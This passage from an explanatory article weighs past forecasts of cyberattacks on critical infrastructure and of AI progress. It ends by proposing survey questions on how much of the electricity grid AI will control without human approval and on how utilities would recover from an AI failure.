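Gartner has made similar predictions before, mostly about attacks. ITPro's *G20 country due 'critical infrastructure attack' by 2015* describes one from about 2010. Gartner (2021) predicted that attackers would use industrial control systems to harm or kill people, and in another release (2021) it predicted that a G20 country would answer a cyberattack with military force. TechTarget's *Gartner* attributes the prediction of deaths to Voster, the analyst who now warns about misconfigured AI.

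| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack damages a G20 country's critical infrastructure | End of 2015 | Debatable: an attack in 2012 wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, but oil production continued |
| A G20 country answers a cyberattack on infrastructure with a declared physical attack | 2024 | No known case |
| Attackers use industrial control systems to harm or kill people | 2025 | No confirmed death; an attack in January 2024 left more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, without heating in freezing weather |

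Gartner's *3 Planning Assumptions for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems of Critical Infrastructure* acknowledges that the field is too new for highly accurate security predictions and says its predictions are meant to draw attention to important scenarios. The 2028 forecast is best read in the same way. Even a utility that isn't convinced by the forecast's timing can test whether its staff could override a malfunctioning model.

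Marcus has also assessed one of his own forecasts, a prediction in Politico that the largest cyberattack in history would come soon. In November 2026 he judged it largely correct apart from the year, citing a reported attack on the websites of 178 organisations. His verdict was generous, at least by the number of organisations affected, because the 2023 theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit affected more than 2,000.

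Forecasters have also often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. It happened in 2025. That year, Brookings found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By 2026, agents were completing many of OpenAI's own research tasks.

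Narayanan and Kapoor describe Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology as eerily accurate, but say that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. These few selected cases aren't a fair sample, but they suggest that being right about how fast AI improves doesn't make someone right about when it will cause a disaster.

Vague wording makes such records hard to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when machines will match human intelligence. Forecasters gave a 95 percent chance that this would happen by 2040, but the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A high score on those exams would show little about whether an AI could safely restart a power station.

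Researchers could learn more about the danger to infrastructure by asking experts three questions. How much of a country's electricity demand will AI control without human approval by 2030? Will an official investigation find that an AI error blacked out at least a million people for a day before then? And will the utility be able to restore power without that AI? Two experts who agree on the first answer but not the others disagree about engineering and recovery. If they differ only because one expects AI to control far more of the grid by 2030, they disagree about how fast AI will be adopted, and yearly records could start to settle that.
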